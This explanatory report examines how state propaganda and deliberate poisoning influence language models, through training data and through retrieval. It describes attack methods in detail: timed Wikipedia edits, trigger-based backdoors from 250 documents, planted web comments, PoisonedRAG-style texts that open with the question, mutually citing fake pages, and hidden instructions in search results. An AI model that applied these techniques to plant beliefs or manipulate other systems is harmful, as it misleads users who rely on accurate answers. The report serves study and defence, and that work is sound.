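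Many of these phrases are slogans, such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences" that officials recite in speeches. A model could learn them from a university notice or a foreign newspaper, even if its training data contained no scripted articles. Waight and colleagues also got models to reproduce some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles, or copies of them, were in the training data.

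### What additional training did to answers

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a small open model that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, or general web pages with no state-coordinated text. They then gave every version the same English-language training in answering questions and asked it about China's leaders and institutions.

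The differences were obvious when they asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy.

| Additional training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, because power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system that separates the party from the government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a socialist democracy |

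GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each new answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. If the training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it picked the new answer almost 80% of the time. This percentage measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

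All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect came from training on Chinese text in general. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news about similar events, which suggests that the government's wording and choice of facts mattered too. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

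This is the best evidence that state text can change a model's answers, because the researchers controlled the training data. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most. Its earlier training data also included little Chinese text, whereas a commercial model would be trained on the same articles among millions of other Chinese pages. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge not knowing how closely it resembles commercial training.

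### The same questions in different languages

If state text has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each was written in. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the one originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, about what guessing would produce.

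With AI models as judges, the figure rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, so better models evidently did not correct the difference.

It also appeared when the researchers used real people's questions about Xi or the Communist Party. In a sample of Chinese political requests to ChatGPT, half were for writing, such as school essays or work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. A student who has to write an essay praising the party may want the official line, so a favourable answer to such a request doesn't necessarily mislead anyone.

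The researchers then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, since those countries' own media are more likely to have supplied much of the training text in that language. They asked four models about each country's politics in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with little press freedom, the models' answers tended to favour the government more in the national language than in English. In countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more critical in the national language.

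All four models are now obsolete, but the researchers report in Good Authority that they found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

The comparison between countries is still only a correlation. Models might write more blandly in languages they know poorly, and so sound more favourable to everyone. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. It is harder to rule out that people in these countries write more favourably about their governments, out of conviction or fear.

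Censorship could also produce the pattern without any propaganda, by removing criticism from the web. The Llama experiment shows that adding state media text can make answers more favourable, but the comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of added praise from that of missing criticism. A government that controls the press usually both publishes praise and suppresses criticism.

### Influence without an attack

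Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning but note that it "does not necessarily require intent". In Good Authority, they add that they have no evidence that governments tried to influence language models in the past. Many of the scripted articles also predate ChatGPT and were presumably written for Chinese newspaper readers.

An operator who wants to poison a model has to get enough planted pages past crawlers and filters to affect it. A government that controls the press already publishes in bulk, usually without a paywall, and repeats the same phrases for years. Its influence should be greatest in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar effect with official vaccination schedules, so the mechanism works for useful information as well as propaganda.

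Li and colleagues found that the share of state media varies widely by language. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but only 1.0% of the Russian pages. These figures include any broadcaster that a state owns or funds, even if it is editorially independent. In Norwegian Nynorsk, state media supply 7.7% of the pages, all from public broadcasters with editorial independence. Even in Uyghur, only 58.5% of the state media pages come from outlets that the researchers class as state-controlled. That class now includes the US-funded Radio Free Asia, whose Uyghur service is critical of Beijing.

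The controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after mid-2024, when independent broadcasters began blocking crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold. This gives some support to FDD's argument that publishers who block AI companies leave more room for state propaganda.

The 93% is less alarming than it sounds because all state media made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. The controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% over that period, though it was higher in early 2017, at roughly 0.36%. Li and colleagues point out that a share of news pages would be more informative than a share of the whole web, but they did not calculate one.

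The lack of intent also makes the influence harder to filter out. A developer can remove a propaganda network by blocking its domains, but 88% of the Chinese documents that matched state text came from outside the government and news websites that Waight and colleagues could identify. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) examined search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream websites carried such material too. A developer could instead remove every page that contains state wording, but for some political keywords that would delete almost a quarter of the Chinese pages, including some that quote the government to criticise it.

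## Experiments on poisoning pretraining data

Most of the state text in Common Crawl probably got there without anyone trying to influence an AI system. An attacker who wants to influence one has to get text into its training corpus, and enough of it to affect the model. Researchers have studied the first problem by examining how developers collect their data, and the second by training models on corpora they poisoned themselves.

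### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption on ten popular image datasets. These datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the lists were made.

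By the time someone downloads the images listed in a dataset, some of the websites' domain names have expired and are for sale. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. COYO-700M, another large dataset, had the same weakness on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

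"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes an image model trained on a private copy of LAION-400M in which the researchers had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers found no sign of a real attack of this kind. In one dataset, only one domain had changed owners and then served different pictures, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

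Lists of links matter less for language models because Common Crawl distributes the saved text itself. Wikipedia is vulnerable because developers usually take its text from dated snapshots, which appear on a predictable schedule. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would have reached a snapshot. They based this on 18 months of Wikipedia's records and made no edits themselves. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

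Other researchers have turned the 6.5% into a share of whole corpora. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the data for OLMo, an open model, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone. This assumes that the attacker tries to alter every article, which Carlini and colleagues think bans and rate limits would prevent. It also depends on the corpus. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus for OLMo, and the same multiplication there gives about 0.004%. (One share counts text and the other counts documents, so the comparison is rough.)

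After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added a cryptographic hash for each image, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original file. Many of the others had probably just been resized or compressed. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the available images, nearly all of them harmless. Three datasets that appeared after the warning had no hashes.

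For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed snapshotting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that editors could correct it. They estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Common Crawl is harder to protect because nobody reviews its pages, honest pages change constantly, and there is no trusted original to compare them with.

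### 250 documents and a trigger

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a percentage of the corpus, which made large models look safe. One-tenth of a percent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, more than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens.

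The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into each corpus, to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the larger models' extra clean text did not dilute their effect.

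The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the percentage when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The same was true when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that follows pretraining. In the German test, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Clean data probably doesn't dilute the poison because no clean document contains the trigger, so the model never learns a different response to it. A planted wartime claim about a town is much easier to dilute, because the corpus may contain thousands of other articles about that town, and many of them may contradict the claim.

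Souly and colleagues did not test any claim about the world, so their experiment does not show that 250 articles can change a model's answers about a war. They also say they did not show that the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Changing ordinary answers

Zhang and colleagues had tested both backdoors and belief manipulation a year earlier. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained them further to be helpful and safe chatbots. For belief manipulation, the poisoned documents were conversations in which an assistant always gave the attacker's answer to one of 100 comparisons. Half compared products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half had a correct answer, but the planted conversations gave the wrong one, such as that California is larger than Texas.

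After the chatbot training, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's answers more often than clean models did. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish also survived, even when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001% of the pretraining data. A backdoor meant to switch off the models' safety training did not survive.

The researchers did not test belief manipulation below 0.1%, so their result does not establish the minimum dose needed. Even 0.1% was a large dose of 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if they divided it evenly. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens in total.

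In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tried to overturn facts that models already knew, such as the capital of France. They continued pretraining existing Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 subjects, varying the proportion of false statements.

| False share of the statements | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

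When half the statements were false, the models repeated the falsehood in only about three answers in ten. According to the abstract, poisoning of "50–100%" turned more than 55% of answers false, but this happened only when the share of false statements was highest.

The conditions were artificial. The extra training text contained only these statements, which probably exaggerates the effect, since a real update would scatter them among millions of other pages. But the test may also understate the effect of false claims about new events, such as the shelling of a market. The models' earlier training data had included the capital of France many times, but would have included nothing about an event that had just happened. Propagandists may find it easier to supply the first account of an event than to replace an established one.

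The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the share of false statements from the effect of their number, because Churina and colleagues kept the total number of statements the same. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-tuning, suggests that the share can matter. It found that a planted shift in a model's sentiment depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and that filtering the data did not reliably remove the shift.

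### The HalfLife estimate

In all these training experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the corpus. A real attacker's text has to get past the crawler and the developer's filters first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often it would. They studied readers' comments, which let strangers add text to websites that they do not own. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the previous stage:

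P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

| Term | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P(injectable) | Share of 181,857 Common Crawl pages with comments | 3.4% |
| P(captured) | Share of planted comments left after software extracted the page's text | 71.9% |
| P(not filtered) | Share of those pages that passed the filters for Dolma 3 | 5.5% |

To avoid polluting real websites, the researchers replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages. During filtering, 28.8% of the pages passed general rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality test, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three steps.

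Multiplying 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 gives about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) for 250 planted comments to reach the corpus.

That number includes pages without comments. An attacker who went only to pages with comments would need to try 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300. But this estimate leaves out several obstacles. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the chance of inclusion across all pages, with or without comments, would fall to 0.03%, and the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators or spam filters removing the comment, or for the crawler failing to return to the page after the comment is posted.

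A bigger problem is that Graf and colleagues take their target of 250 from the backdoor experiment. The documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. The comments also make ordinary claims in fluent English instead of linking a trigger to gibberish. Neither study shows that 250 such comments would have any effect.

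Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. The comparison is correct, but 0.13% is an upper limit. To reach it, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, about 68 million pages in a monthly crawl of two billion.

The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, the researchers found no text advertisements, and 93% of the slots were empty. Most advertisements load through JavaScript, so Common Crawl misses them, as it missed Glassbridge's articles. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but three-quarters of them held sealed frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The only text they could extract was Google's automatic links and stray code.

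### Training on planted comments

Graf and colleagues then tested how the comments would affect models if they did get into the training data. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing one of three amounts of poisoned text. The poisoned text favoured one company over another: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

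The researchers tested each base model before and after instruction tuning (further training on examples of good answers), which used no poisoned data. The table shows how many percentage points each poisoned model moved towards the attacker's choice, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
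|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The base models shifted a great deal. At the highest dose, the largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 71.5%.

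The results for base models also fit the rule that the amount of poison matters more than its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a given percentage means more poison for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model received about 260,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.01% dose and moved 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model received a similar amount, about 284,000, at a tenth of that dose (0.001%) and moved 11.1 points. Across the table, the shift grows roughly with the number of poisoned tokens and levels off near 20 points after a few million. Clean text may dilute this kind of claim very little because few web pages say outright that Renault is better than Citroën. It would dilute claims about a heavily reported war more.

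Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept 40% of its shift, the 709-million model 4% and the 1.3-billion model 14%. Graf and colleagues summarise this as "under 15%" for the two largest models, but that holds only for the highest dose. At the lower doses, the 1.3-billion model kept about a fifth. The remaining shift may be partly noise, since the researchers used only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, 60 in total. A shift of two or three percentage points corresponds to one or two questions.

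The format of the planted text also affected how much of the shift survived tuning in the largest model. The table's figures are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. The researchers also tried plain questions and answers marked "Q" and "A", and the same text with no labels. At the highest dose, all three formats moved the base model by 18 or 19 points. After tuning, the two labelled formats left shifts of 2.6 and 2.2 points, while the unlabelled one, which looked most like ordinary writing, left none (−0.3).

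Tuning does not always remove the influence of ordinary prose. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese news articles, and the effect survived instruction tuning, although the articles came at the very end of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also found that belief manipulation persisted, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The dose does not explain the disagreement with the comments experiment, because the largest model in that experiment received about 50 times as much poison per comparison. The reason may be that the two teams used different data and methods for the later training. Applying both kinds of training to the same poisoned model would help settle the question.

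The smallest dose of poisoned data for the 1.3-billion-parameter model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. That dose moved the tuned model by only 2.3 points. At HalfLife's success rate, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to plant that many comments.

### Damage to a model's general quality

An attacker may simply want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much less accurately models predict clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grows. Their results fit a power law:

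Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

A simple theory predicts that a equals 2. Training on clean data ideally leaves the model's weights at a point of minimum error, where a small change in the weights hardly raises the error. If poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, the error rises in proportion to ε², so one-tenth as much poison would do one-hundredth of the damage.

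The exponent Halder and colleagues observed was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. They suggest that rare, extreme examples are responsible. These examples carry useful information, so a learner that limits their influence resists poison but also learns less from clean data. In one version of their mathematical model, this trade-off gives an exponent of 1.5 when data is plentiful and about 0.67 when it is scarce. With an exponent of 1.5, one-tenth as much poison does about one-thirtieth of the damage, so small doses are more harmful than the simple theory predicts.

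These experiments used larger proportions of poisoned data than the attack studies and did not measure backdoors or beliefs. A model could also repeat a planted claim about one town while its overall perplexity hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only general quality could miss the claim.

### What filtering and rewriting remove

Ordinary data cleaning offers some protection. In the HalfLife tests, it removed about 94% of the pages whose planted comments had survived text extraction. It also removed about 93% of the same kind of page with its original comments, so most of the removals were not due to the planted comments. The filters judge whole pages, so a false comment is more likely to pass if the rest of the page is good. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly revise comments to get them past the filters, but this did not significantly improve their survival.

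Deduplication made no difference, because the planted comments were on different pages and the software compared whole documents. A blocklist of propaganda domains, like the one used for TildeOpen, would not catch comments on respectable websites either.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages containing four kinds of poison.

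| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the user's prompt | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to an unsafe answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting keeps the meaning of a page and discards what looks like noise, so it removes meaningless triggers very well but leaves most of the claims. In the third case, 70% of the unsafe answers survived, but nearly always without the trigger. Rewriting would probably have destroyed most of the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, but a trigger that was an ordinary word, such as the name of a town, might well survive.

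Zhang and colleagues expected something similar from filters. A perplexity filter may catch gibberish, and a toxicity filter may catch some unsafe answers, but a fluent sentence saying that California is larger than Texas is neither gibberish nor toxic. Only a check against other sources would show that it is false.

Another approach is to look for poisoned examples as a group. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of images and captions. It assumes that poisoned examples must pull a model in the same direction, which leaves a shared pattern. The filter suppressed many of the attacks in tests on 19 configurations, but it also removed harmless examples from clean data, and its developers accept that an attacker could adapt to it. Genuine reports of one event also share a pattern, so a similar filter for news might discard the most widely covered stories.

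Anomaly detectors have performed poorly on text in at least one test. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones in mathematics training data. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary mathematics questions and answers. Most detector settings found none of them. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

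Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments from pages before training or filter them more strictly. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find text that someone added later. A record of where each text came from would also help. Removing comments would prevent poisoning through them, but it would also discard a lot of genuine discussion. It would not remove a false article on a propagandist's own website, where the planted text is the main content of the page.

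Developers could test these defences on their own commercial models. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain in the finished chatbot. Developers could test belief manipulation in the same way by planting harmless false claims.

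## Planted documents in search and retrieval

A retrieval system passes the model only a handful of documents for each question, so an attacker needs to get planted texts into that handful rather than compete with the trillions of tokens in a training corpus. In experiments, a few planted texts have been enough to decide the answer once retrieved, although success depends heavily on what else the system finds.

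### How a retrieval system ranks documents

A retrieval system has a database of texts, a retriever that searches it, and a language model that writes the answer. The retriever turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the retriever turns it into a vector too and scores each text by its similarity to the question. The model receives the *k* highest-scoring texts, where *k* is a small number such as five or ten.

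One common score is the dot product. The retriever multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with an obvious meaning. Suppose instead that each vector has only two, and that the first roughly measures how much a text is about shelling and the second how much it is about the market. A user asks who shelled the market. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), and *k* is 2.

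| Text | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report quoting both armies | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| Monitors' statement that nobody yet knows who fired | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| Visitors' guide to the market | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

The model receives the newspaper report and the monitors' statement, so it can answer that each army blames the other and nobody has established the truth. Then the propagandists publish their article blaming the defenders, with the vector (0.96, 0.28). It scores 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.94, which puts it second and moves the monitors' statement down to third. The model no longer receives that statement. It receives the newspaper report, in which the two armies accuse each other, and the propagandists' article, which appears to settle the matter.

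The propagandists did not have to alter the monitors' statement or even score higher than the newspaper. The score measures how well a text matches the question, so a false text can score as high as a true one. Web search engines also use other signals, such as which sites link to a page, and keep their exact formulas secret.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the founding experiment, argues that a planted text must meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition).

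The conditions can conflict, because a text identical to the question would almost certainly be retrieved but would contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore started each planted text with the question, word for word, and followed it with a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the false answer as fact, for example that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. Writing such a text required no access to the database, the retriever or the model that would answer.

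They planted five texts for each of 100 questions per database. The results below are for PaLM 2, a Google model.

| Database | Texts in it | Correct answers without the attack | Attacker's answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (from Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (from Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (from web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The attack succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time across all eight models tested. Five texts are only about 0.0002% of the smallest database, but their share hardly matters because texts that score low for a question never reach the model. The attack worked just as well on a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

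Zou and colleagues also tested each half of the planted text separately. Planting only the question produced the attacker's answer in 2–6% of cases, while planting only the false passage produced it in 69%, 100% and 57% of cases in the three databases. The false passage alone is closer to an ordinary propaganda article, whose writer doesn't know exactly how users will word their questions.

The headline figures come from an extreme situation. The researchers planted five texts for a retriever that returned five, so on Natural Questions about 96% of what the model received was planted. The experiment mostly shows that a model will repeat its sources when they all agree, which is also what happens in a data void. When the researchers raised the number of texts retrieved (*k*), the model received more texts that weren't planted, and the attack succeeded less often. It also did worse against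 agents that could search several times before answering, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52%.

### Newer attacks and newer models

Later attacks use fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes *CorruptRAG*, which uses one text per question and reportedly outperforms earlier methods. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), the planted text presents the false answer as a correction that "the latest data confirms". The text is usually retrieved alongside honest ones, and this wording presumably encourages the model to disregard those as outdated.

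All these attacks target a fixed database. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied the open web instead, adding one invented website to genuine search results. It tested 17 models on 300 cases covering misinformation, advertising, biased content, harmful output and hidden instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did worst, giving the unsafe answer 90.5% of the time in the simplest set-up. Misinformation that was hard to check misled the models most, and models that reason at length before answering generally did better.

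The 90.5% does not estimate how often a fake website would fool a chatbot in practice, because Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if the fake site had already misled a baseline system. This removed the cases that were easy for the defence. They also set every case after the models' training data ended, so the models could not know the truth from training. That condition is fair for breaking news but not for older subjects.

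They also looked at what search engines return when no documents have been planted. Of 8,933 top-ranked results for typical user queries, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. In another test, they asked a system 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search. Searching changed 46 answers, often in favour of a risky or unproven treatment.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of recent models, reported in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They gave 13 models 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, replaced up to three of the top ten search results with planted ones, and counted how often the models recommended the attacker's product or service.

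| Planted material | Average success | Success against the most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False claims hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page imitating an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
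| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

These models almost never obeyed the hidden instructions, but many accepted a claim that seemed to have support. Results varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so in 25.8%.

Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources made the claim. Repeating the same source did not help the attacker, nor did a higher position in the results. If this also holds for political claims, forty copies of the market article would be barely more persuasive than one, but a news story, a think-tank paper and a forum post, each written differently, could be much more persuasive. The Social Design Agency's false think tanks would then deserve more attention than the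 Pravda network's enormous output.

Counting only outright recommendations understates the effect of these attacks. Among the failed attacks that used pages citing one another, 15.0% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim. The figure was 2.5% for failed attacks with hidden instructions, which mostly did nothing, so random variation probably explains only a small part of the 15.0%.

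The study has two big limits as evidence about influence operations. It concerns products, about which models may have few firm beliefs, and it assumes that the attacker has already got the pages into the top results, which is often the hard part.

### From search rankings to generative engine optimisation

People have manipulated search rankings for as long as search engines have existed. Search engines in the 1990s ranked pages largely by the words on them, so website owners repeated popular search terms, sometimes in white text on a white background. After Google began treating links from other sites as a sign of quality, manipulators built link farms, groups of sites that existed mainly to link to one another. In 2003, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became Google's top result for that phrase. In 2007, Google changed its software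 to stop such pranks.

Attacks on AI retrieval closely resemble older search-engine spam. PoisonedRAG opens its planted text with the user's question, which is a form of keyword stuffing, and three planted pages that cite one another form a small link farm.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) applies search marketing techniques to chatbots. Miller values the market at $1.01 billion in 2025 and cites a projection of more than $17 billion by 2034, though forecasts for such a young industry are little more than guesses. Much of the work is legitimate, as when a hospital rewrites its pages so that chatbots quote them correctly. *GEO-Flag* (2026), a study of how to detect optimised pages, describes a deceptive use, in which an operator publishes a false claim on one website and cites it from another. The citation leads to a real page, but the operator controls both sites.

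GEO is not very dependable. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a comparison of Google Search, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), found that chance has a large effect on which sources appear each time someone asks a question. Gemini and AI Overviews also had less in common with each other than either had with ordinary search, so a page that does well in one may never appear in the other. This may matter less to a propagandist who is content to reach some of the people asking about the market, some of the time, than to a hotel chain that wants steady bookings.

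### Live demonstrations

Early in 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort a successful attempt can take. He published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website, which had little traffic. In it, he invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his ranking as fact to people who asked about it. He describes the attempt in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

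This is unusually clear evidence that a planted page changed an answer. The contest never took place, so the chatbots are very unlikely to have learned about it from a reputable newspaper or from their training data. It is also an easier case than most, because nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and Germain's article both created that data void and filled it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named him as champion. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because other pages now mentioned it, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a single established account makes a rival one harder to plant. It also suggests that fact-checkers may add to a claim's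 apparent support by debunking it, if the software counts the repetition but doesn't process the denial.

Ferdinand's *When the Internet Lies to AI*, a post on a personal security blog, describes a June 2026 hoax in which members of a Reddit forum published stories that Donald Trump had died of rabies after J.D. Vance infected him. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist reported this as fact, citing Reddit posts, a fake local news site and some unrelated pages. Millions of pages mention Trump, but presumably hardly any had discussed whether he had rabies. A data void can therefore exist on a narrow question about even a very well-known person.

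Commercial examples are more worrying because people might act on the answers. Germain says he found health answers that drew on a fake study a company had put online, and financial answers that drew on sponsored content. He also cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it used a list in which the company that wrote it ranked itself first.

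### Why it starts and ends quickly

Germain's article took effect within a day because the chatbots' weights did not have to change. Adding a text to a retrieval database means calculating one more vector, after which the text can appear in the next answer. Poisoned training data, by contrast, has no effect until the developer releases a new model. Removing a text from the database is in principle as simple as adding it, because the next search cannot return the text once someone has deleted it and its vector.

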